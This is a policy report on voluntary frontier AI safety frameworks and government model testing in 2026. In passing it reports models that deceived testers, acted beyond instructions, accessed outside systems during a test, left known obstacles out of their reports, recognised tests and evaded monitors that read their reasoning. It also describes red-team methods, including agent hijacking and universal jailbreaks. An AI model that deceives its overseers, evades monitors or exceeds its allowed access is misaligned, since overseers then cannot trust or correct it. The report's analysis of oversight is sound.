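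| Incident response | Named staff follow a plan when something goes wrong | AI 800-1; the Hiroshima code covers recording and sharing incidents |

The general codes mostly call for safeguards that the public can see, such as labels and reports. The technical measures that would stop an attacker appear only in NIST's draft, as examples that developers can choose from. NIST wants evidence that a safeguard works before a developer relies on it. It warns that models trained to refuse a request will often comply if an attacker rewords it.

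Staged access is most useful to a developer that intends to publish a model's weights. NIST suggests offering such a model through the developer's own servers first, to learn how people use it while the developer can still withdraw it.

The companies in the White House commitments agreed to develop watermarks or records of origin for audio and visual content, and tools for checking whether their systems had made a particular item. The label should identify the service but need not identify the user. The commitment excludes text and content that nobody would mistake for reality. The G7 code, as published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, applies to AI-generated content in general, but only "where technically feasible". It also encourages disclaimers that tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Labels can help people who receive a fake video, but they don't prevent a model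 from giving advice on weapons.

In the White House commitments, companies agreed to reward outsiders who report weaknesses, but they made no general promise to monitor for misuse after release. AI 800-1 recommends that developers do both and consider using drills to practise their response to urgent incidents.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a rare public case of a developer cancelling a finished model on safety grounds. The company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and planned to launch the new model in October. The model was expected to be much better at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

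OpenAI shelved a new model because of its results on alignment tests, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. The article also reports that the model was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for directions.

The High and Critical thresholds are based on what a model can do, whereas these findings were about what it tends to do. The two are connected because a deceptive model is more dangerous if it is also very capable. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, had promised "a very high standard for alignment" for models with advanced cyber capabilities. According to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI had also introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can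 use it. However, neither the "very high standard" nor the "bar" that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet is a numerical threshold.

Outsiders learned of the decision on 28 September, when the Wall Street Journal reported it and OpenAI confirmed it. Jain's statement described the behaviour but did not show how far the model had fallen short. The White House commitments and the Hiroshima code call for public reports only for significant releases, so neither requires a report on a model the developer holds back. The public may therefore learn least about cases where a safety standard changed a decision.

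In November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders could see much more this time. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on each tracked risk, the safeguards, internal use and "Blocker Deception". OpenAI found that the model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biological and chemical risks. It was also OpenAI's first externally released model to reach High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI released it with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. Crossing even the highest threshold therefore led to more safeguards rather than a halt, as the Preparedness Framework allows.

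The new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a critical commentary on the system card, argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them.

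That criticism is reasonable, but it does not show that the release was a mistake. The cancellation shows that a voluntary standard can stop a commercially important launch. Outsiders cannot establish whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, because OpenAI had not published that standard as a measurable threshold.

### Anthropic says it has crossed its research threshold

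On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The finding concerned the company's whole research effort, and no single model was awaiting release. Anthropic based it on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than on what it had observed from current models.

The policy's words "observe or expect" allow such a finding and let Anthropic act before the acceleration has fully arrived, which is useful for a risk that could grow quickly. They also make the finding a forecast, which outsiders cannot check by repeating a test. Outsiders had some independent evidence from the evaluator METR, which had estimated five days earlier that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR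 found most informative.

Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. Its models now count as "highly capable" under the policy. If a risk report on such models leaves out information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk, at least one external reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish comments. The trust approves the reviewer.

The policy requires Anthropic to delay development in two situations, both of which depend on competitors. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead, meaning that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. In the second, all competitors with comparable models have strong safety measures, and Anthropic must delay as needed until it matches them. Neither rule applies if competitors are close behind and lack strong safety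 measures. Outsiders might most want a halt in that situation, but Anthropic thinks that stopping alone would do the least good then.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The threshold did not require a six-week delay, so Anthropic chose the length itself.

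### Can a developer move its own threshold?

Critics object that a threshold means little if the developer can rewrite it as its models approach. The changelog in Anthropic's policy gives them plenty of material:

- In October 2024 Anthropic turned its threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without help, into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would lead to more testing but would no longer trigger stronger safeguards automatically.
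- In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to stop. It first applied ASL-3 to a model that same month.
- In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause development if capabilities far outstripped safety, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported.
- In April and July 2026 it revised the threshold for automated research. After the July change, steady or slowing progress does not count, even if Anthropic estimates that progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools.

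OpenAI has also changed its rules close to a threshold. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described its Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting its safety rules as its models reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company was tightening controls after an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during a test, so changes made near a threshold do not always weaken the rules.

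The main argument against a fixed threshold is that it would preserve poor measurements. Anthropic's original policy required comprehensive testing every three months, and the company found that this pushed teams to test often rather than develop better tests. It also stopped relying on tests specified in advance, since these could miss new risks or be far too cautious. Anthropic admits that its threshold for automated research "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision narrowed that threshold, but Anthropic still reported crossing it four months later, which counts against the suspicion that it made the change to avoid crossing it.

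This reply is a good defence of changing how a company measures a risk, but a much weaker one of changing what the company must do once it has found the risk, which was the point of the February rewrite. Anthropic relies for the second change on its argument that if careful developers stopped alone, careless ones would set the pace of development.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the rewrite as a matter of trust because Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. By Mowshowitz's account, Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes, thinks the specific commitments were themselves a mistake. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the update, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make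 similar ones. But Anthropic also signed the Seoul commitments, and the current policy is hard to reconcile with their promise to halt, which, in Freshfields' summary, does not depend on what competitors do.

Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy after consulting the trust, and the company publishes each new version with a record of the differences. Critics can therefore see when a threshold changes, but they cannot prevent it. A developer could answer much of their objection by reporting its next results against both the old and new wording. Readers would then know whether the revision had changed the outcome, and the developer could still adopt a better measure.

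## How governments test models before release

Some governments test unreleased models themselves to get evidence that does not come from the companies selling them. In the United States and Britain, testers can examine a model only if its developer agrees, and they have no power of their own to stop its release, even if they find problems.

### The American agreements

CAISI has renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, it announced further agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Meta, another large American developer, was not among them.

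Only an outline of the agreements' terms is public. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes evaluations before release, further assessment afterwards, and joint research. Developers frequently provide versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other parts of the government may take part and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials working on AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments.

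The centre concentrates on risks to national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. This leaves out many of the 12 risks on NIST's own list for generative AI, including privacy and harmful bias. The developer's tests may be the only ones that cover those risks before release.

By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased. The figure is hard to interpret because NIST did not say how many evaluations took place before release or how many led a developer to change something. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

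### Two evaluations that reached the public

The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its full release in December 2024 and published their results that month. They examined its abilities in hacking, biology, and software and AI development, and compared it with earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

For the hacking tests, the American team used 40 publicly available challenges. The o1 model solved 18 (45%), compared with 14 (35%) for the best of the other models tested. It solved every challenge that any of the others had solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them had. In another test, the models had to improve other machine-learning models and were scored on a scale from 0% (no improvement) to 100% (the most that human experts had achieved). The o1 model averaged 48%, and the best of the other models tested averaged 49%.

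These results gave officials an early indication that o1 was somewhat better at hacking and no better at AI research. The evidence is modest because the testers had limited time and o1 led in hacking by only four challenges, a difference that chance could explain. The institutes did not use the results to declare o1 safe or unsafe, and OpenAI alone decided to release it.

In the second case, OpenAI gave the American centre early access in July 2025 to ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a web browser and other software for its user. The centre's staff used this access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version. By OpenAI's account that September, they found two new security flaws. The flaws, since repaired, could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using for that session and impersonate the user on other websites the user was logged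 in to.

At first the flaws looked useless because OpenAI's other defences blocked attempts to exploit them. The testers then combined them with agent hijacking, an attack that hides new instructions in text the agent reads, such as a web page. The combined attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

The discovery is a good argument for government testing. The team recognized that two apparently harmless flaws were dangerous only because it knew both conventional hacking and the weaknesses of AI agents. But it found the flaws after customers already had the product. Early access had only let the testers begin their work, so a government that stopped testing on release day would probably have missed them.

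### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The agreements with CAISI cover national security in general, but Section 3 of President Trump's June order, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), covers only models with advanced cyber capabilities. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber agency CISA 60 days to carry it out, in consultation with NIST and White House officials. The NSA collects foreign electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

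The agencies first had to develop a classified benchmarking process that measures how capable models are at cyber operations. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model has reached it, after consulting other officials. The government may share its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn why its model did or didn't reach the threshold.

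Next, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can do three things:

- ask the government to determine whether a model still under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
- work with the government to choose those partners

The trusted partners are meant to use the model defensively. If a model is good at finding software flaws, a power company or software maker with early access can repair its systems before criminals get the same help. Another part of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might need such access.

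The 30 days end when the partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer plans to give its partners a model on 1 October, it could give the government access from 1 September, but two days' access would also fit the text because the order sets no minimum. The order also doesn't specify how long the partners have the model before the public does, so public release might come on 2 October or in December. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advise developers to plan for the possible delay and to consider obtaining security clearances for staff.

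Shortening the review from the 90 days in the May draft affects slow tests most. Testers can run automated benchmarks in days, and a good red team can achieve a lot in a month, but an uplift study may need more than a month just to recruit participants. The Congressional Research Service lists three possible gaps in the order. The review may be too short to identify the risks, major developers may decline to take part, and the criteria may be so narrow that they miss important models.

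Section 3 sets no procedure for what happens if the government finds something alarming. The developer does not have to fix the model, and the government does not have to tell anyone. The final clause, on licensing, prevents officials from treating the section as authority to require approval before a release. Officials keep their powers under other laws, and the same month the administration used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models.

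The NSA would struggle to designate an unreleased model that nobody has shown it, so the arrangement works best for companies that already expect to be covered and want to cooperate. A developer that would rather not know whether it is covered could release its model without asking.

### The framework that the government finished and kept

The 60 days ended on 1 August 2026. On 3 August the White House announced that it had finalised the framework, but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). An official also described the framework as final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

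The next day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies went to Washington to review the framework. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes the text they saw as the current draft and says it was unclear whether the framework was finished. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom the title quotes, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

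Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that the agency has a key role in the programme and that the deputy director did not say which companies were participating. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the industry the framework covers.

Some developers know much less about the framework than others. In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. Stan reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) that open-source developers had been largely left out of the preview. A company that has read the criteria can prepare for them, while a smaller competitor has to guess. The timing also matters more to developers of open models, since the order assumes a gradual release, first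 to the government, then to partners and then to everyone. They can follow that sequence, but once they publish the weights they cannot act on anything the government finds later.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. In September the government released 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted. According to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), they revealed little beyond the involvement of Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Ethan Klein, the chief technology officer. Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer in the case, told Marcus that terms known only to the most powerful political and economic actors are "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse", and argued that more openness would prevent mistakes.

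The two sides reached an agreement later in September. But the administration then sent a letter from the Office of the National Cyber Director declining to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework remained unpublished.

### How much of this needs to be secret?

The administration has defended the voluntary design more fully than the secrecy. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry to balance innovation and security", in a statement quoted in IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. NIST similarly says that the testing agreements needed enough flexibility to keep up with rapid changes in AI. This is reasonable, because two parties can add a new kind of test to their agreement in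 a week, whereas a regulation usually takes months to amend.

The order gives some indication of why officials want confidentiality. It makes the benchmark classified and requires protections for developers' intellectual property and against leaks by insiders. Forlini could not establish whether the administration kept the whole framework private for national security reasons or because it did not want advice from outside experts.

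Classifying the test questions is easy to defend. A developer that had them could train its model to do well or, if it wanted to avoid designation, to do badly. The questions might also reveal which attacks the government considers most dangerous, or which ones its own hackers use. A hostile state could use a published threshold to estimate how capable a model must be to worry the NSA.

The reasons for keeping test questions secret do not apply to the review procedure. The government could publish how a company applies, how long a review normally takes, who sees the model, how it chooses trusted partners, how many models it has reviewed, and what a developer can do if it disagrees with a designation. In AITE, NIST already keeps only the test data private. School examinations also combine secret questions with public rules, and the administration has not explained why this would fail here.

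The arrangement also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems will be a target because they will hold sensitive details about models alongside data on cyber threats. Participating companies may face detailed questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-teaming results. A developer that has spent heavily on protecting its model weights has reason to ask how well the government protects its copy of them.

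### The NSA as author, judge and customer

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA help set the standard and then decide whether a model meets it. If the benchmark is faulty, no outside expert can catch the error. For example, a benchmark might give high scores for solving well-known puzzles but fail to identify a model that is unusually good at planning a long attack. The NSA would then classify the dangerous model as ordinary, which might reassure its developer.

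The NSA may also hope to use the models it tests. Three days after signing the order, Trump directed the national security agencies, in a memorandum called NSPM-11, to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The NSA might therefore be less eager than an independent tester to see a useful ability removed, or to tell the public about it. This doesn't make its measurements wrong, and an agency that conducts cyber operations is well qualified to judge whether a model can help with one.

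The Federation of American Scientists proposes two changes. The first is to use federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors of the standards. These centres have secure facilities and experience with both AI and cybersecurity, and do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The second change is for NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. Without criteria, a bank rejected by the government could not tell whether it had failed a security requirement or lacked the right contacts.

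The federation accepts that another assessor would take time and resources, and a 30-day review leaves little time for one unless the centres check the benchmark before any particular model arrives. The Defense Department pays for much of the centres' work, so they are independent of the developers but not of the government, and are better placed to find technical mistakes than to resist political pressure.

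### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's counterpart to CAISI, part of the government's science department, began as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and took its present name in February 2025. No statute gives it a right to see a model, so it relies on agreements with developers, and the slow start after the Bletchley Park summit showed the weakness of this arrangement.

The British body has since become the better resourced of the two, with more than 100 technical staff by 2025. CAISSI, its American counterpart, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British body's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Levi and colleagues describe the British arrangement as voluntary but say it gives the government "a more institutionalized" role than the American framework does.

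British testers have had unusually deep access to some systems. When UK AISI examined OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, OpenAI provided unreleased prototypes of those safeguards, versions of the model that would not refuse, and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. OpenAI could switch off particular defences so the testers could attack the others separately. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI said some led to engineering fixes or further training of its filters.

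The institute also publishes more. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 systems. For every system they tried, the testers found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards across many harmful requests. In one comparison of two models released six months apart, finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took the testers ten minutes on the earlier model and more than seven hours on the later one. That is a real improvement, although seven hours would not deter a committed attacker. The institute published its December 2026 findings on Claude Mythos 5.2 within weeks of the model's launch.

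| | CAISSI's agreements | Framework under Executive Order 14409 | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Agreement with each developer | Voluntary participation | Agreement with each developer |
| Main subjects | National security risks | Advanced cyber capabilities | Dangerous capabilities, safeguards, alignment |
| Time before release | Not public | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | No fixed period |
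| Own power to demand a model or stop a release | None | None | None |
| Publication | Reports on models paused in June 2026 | Framework and benchmark unpublished | Selected results |

Britain's testing institute can influence a release by finding a flaw early enough for the developer to fix it, or by publishing an embarrassing result. Both depend on the developer continuing to cooperate, which gives the institute a reason to be careful about what it publishes. Outsiders can't measure how this affects its reports, because they don't see the findings it leaves out.

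### Who controls CAISSI?

The American centre used to publish results too, including comparisons of leading Chinese models with American ones. On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who would review the most powerful models and how much the public would see.

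On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials about the pause. His letter says that evaluating frontier AI will become more important as more industries adopt it (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). A fuller copy, *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), credits the centre with earning the trust of leading American developers and publicly showing how Chinese models compare. In August, Congress was still asking why the reports had stopped. By then OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the centre tests, had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

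The centre had not resumed its reports by November, so the public cannot learn the results of its model tests. It still publishes guidance on how developers should test models, such as the November draft on uplift studies.

The centre's leadership was also unsettled. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to manage the centre together, although both work at the White House and the centre belongs to the Commerce Department. The administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to the two men, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying an October report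 by The Information.

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The story is consistent with the October report, which cited a White House official, so the general direction seems well established even though the details are not. In its response to questions, the White House did not address the arrangement but said that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers.

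Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. The president has praised AI companies for the growth they bring, and an official who answers to his advisers may hesitate to report that a major American product is unsafe. An informal arrangement increases this risk because it leaves no clear record of who gave an instruction.

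A White House official gave The Information a more ordinary explanation, that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI. Others argue that the move could give the small centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. Both arguments have some merit. Test results are of little use if they arrive too late for anyone to act on them before a model's release, and the centre's annual budget is about an eighth of what RAND says OpenAI spent on training GPT-4.

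None of the reports shows that anyone has changed a finding. But outsiders could not detect a change while the centre publishes no results. The administration could move the officials and still answer much of the criticism by letting the centre publish non-sensitive results on a fixed schedule, without White House approval. The governments that signed the Paris Declaration have already promised to publish such results.

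The administration has also turned to private checks. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord under which each company would hire an independent external auditor to assess its internal controls (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Such an auditor could check whether a company follows its own procedures, but would not necessarily have the classified knowledge that government testers have. According to ABC News, the administration had not said by November how it would monitor compliance with the accord.

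## What gives voluntary expectations force

Ignoring a voluntary framework breaks no law, but a developer that does so may still face consequences. Officials can use their powers under other laws, and government buyers can refuse its products. A regulator can pursue it for breaking a public promise. Customers can write the same expectations into their contracts, and people it harms can sue. The most dramatic use of government power came in June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409.

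### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 export controls

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. The US government, UK AISI and private testers all helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

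The government then learned that Amazon researchers had reported a weakness in those safeguards. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. The letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models worldwide. Its older models stayed available.

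Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to block the reported technique. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier succeeds over 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, researchers at the government's testing centre, then still called CAISI, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The centre had paused its public reports that month, so outsiders could not read its own assessment.

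On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, in a letter that did not mention Fable 5. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on which other partners could have Mythos 5, although it no longer needed a licence.

### What Anthropic promised

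In the 26 June letter, Lutnick noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. He also reserved the right to revise the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

Anthropic published four commitments when the controls ended:

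- It will give government partners expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release.
- It will quickly notify officials of significant weaknesses and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
- It will provide staff and a significant amount of computing power for joint research.
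- It will work with the government and other companies towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic was already doing some of this work, so not every commitment was a concession. Nothing public shows that the government made the four commitments a condition of lifting the controls. But Lutnick cited Anthropic's cooperation on future releases in the same letter that restored partial access. The first commitment also closely resembles the early access that the executive order invites developers to offer, and Anthropic made it a month before the framework under that order was due.

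### Does export law reach a chatbot?

American export law covers technical knowledge as well as goods. Under its "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company without public consultation. The Commerce Department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

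Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

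Both grounds have problems. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export, and a bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress. The military-intelligence rule applies to particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person worldwide. Mayer Brown calls that use of the rule unprecedented.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, adds that someone who types a question and reads the answer never receives the model's weights or source code. The department could reply that a foreign company can distill the model by asking millions of questions and training a copy on the answers. The essay argues that this reply is weak because the deemed-export rule excludes compiled programs, even though skilled people can work backwards from them to the source code.

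*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a better argument for the government. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and answers that enable a cyberattack might qualify. But this argument supports controlling dangerous answers more clearly than controlling all foreign use, and the letter covered the models themselves.

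No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June to have the order cancelled. The company dropped its case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. A developer that received a similar letter today would face the same uncertainty. It could challenge the order, but the controls on Anthropic's models lasted only 18 days, and few lawsuits finish that quickly.

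### OpenAI limits GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, then asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small set of approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

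OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June gave access to around 20 companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026), and wrote publicly that OpenAI had been planning an open launch. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI said the most capable version did not reach the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It also objected that this kind of government process kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others, and said it should not become "the long-term default".

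In early July the administration gave OpenAI what Axios called a "green light" for a broad launch (quoted in Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). OpenAI did not need a licence and, as far as is publicly known, faced no legal order. Fortune (2026) reported that the company described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's.

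### Is it licensing?

Critics on the right and left both argue that the voluntary framework is coercive in practice. On the day GPT-5.6 came out, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the executive order had created an involuntary licensing system, and that even the administration did not know what a company had to do to get approval. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that the treatment of Anthropic is an implicit threat to every other developer.

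The administration says the framework is voluntary and that it acted against Anthropic because of a specific danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable 5, and that they reluctantly imposed export controls after it refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic told the same outlet that the company had never refused to fix anything, and that the first call contained no details, only a request to take the model down within 90 minutes.

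The export controls were consistent with the order's wording, although the Center for American Progress calls them a "stark contradiction" of the order's clause on licensing. The clause limits only the order's section on frontier models, and Lutnick relied on export law, which the order leaves intact. The clause therefore gives developers little protection.

"Licensing without law" does not quite fit Anthropic's case, because Lutnick imposed an actual licence requirement and cited a statute, though his reading of it is open to serious doubt. The government cited no law in the case of GPT-5.6, but OpenAI was legally free to refuse. The complaint about missing criteria is stronger. The agencies had not finished the framework in June, and Conner (2026) was still asking in October, in *The Many Open Questions*, which models it covered. Nobody has published what OpenAI had to show before its broad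 launch.

The order's text supports the claim that participation is voluntary better than events do. The order gives officials no role in deciding when a model is released to the public, yet they apparently influenced the timing of GPT-5.6's release. OpenAI also agreed to the request while its main competitor's best models were off the market. Fox Business reported, citing several sources, that the government had told Anthropic its release would be the first test case for the new order. If that is correct, officials themselves linked the voluntary order to an action that Anthropic had to obey.

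Developers have reasons to cooperate besides fear. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that leading developers gain from such arrangements because they can help write the rules and use official approval to keep competitors out. That may explain some of their support for the order, but OpenAI's complaint about the GPT-5.6 process suggests that it saw little advantage in that request.

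The administration's claim about specific risks is partly reasonable in Anthropic's case. Someone reported a weakness, the government imposed controls, Anthropic added a safeguard, and the government lifted the controls after testing it. But the controls went far beyond the stated concern about foreign military intelligence, cutting off ordinary customers in friendly countries. Anthropic also found that several less capable models already on the market could do what the report described. It had an obvious interest in that finding, but the government has not published evidence against it. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities.

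No specific weakness in GPT-5.6 is on the public record. Axios's source mentioned security concerns and said the administration was still building its testing framework. Those reasons may justify caution about a very capable model, but they are general and would apply equally to the next one.

"De facto licensing" is a fair description of late June 2026, when two leading developers needed official approval to put their newest models on general sale. It is harder to tell whether the term describes a lasting system, because the framework is secret. The framework also may not cover every developer. According to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a Chinese news report, administration advisers told companies in August that they would not, for now, ask for voluntary testing of open-weight models. The same report cites Jessica Ji of Georgetown University, who thinks a company cannot realistically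 refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk.

### When a company breaks a public promise

In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI reached an accord with Trump on outside audits, called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Its commitments are "morally binding", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a step towards self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*.

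A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences if customers rely on it. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. To win a case, the commission must generally show that a company's claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their decisions. A first case usually ends in an order rather than a fine, but violating the order can lead to large penalties. Facebook settled a case about broken privacy promises in 2012 without paying a penalty, then paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the settlement. State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own laws.

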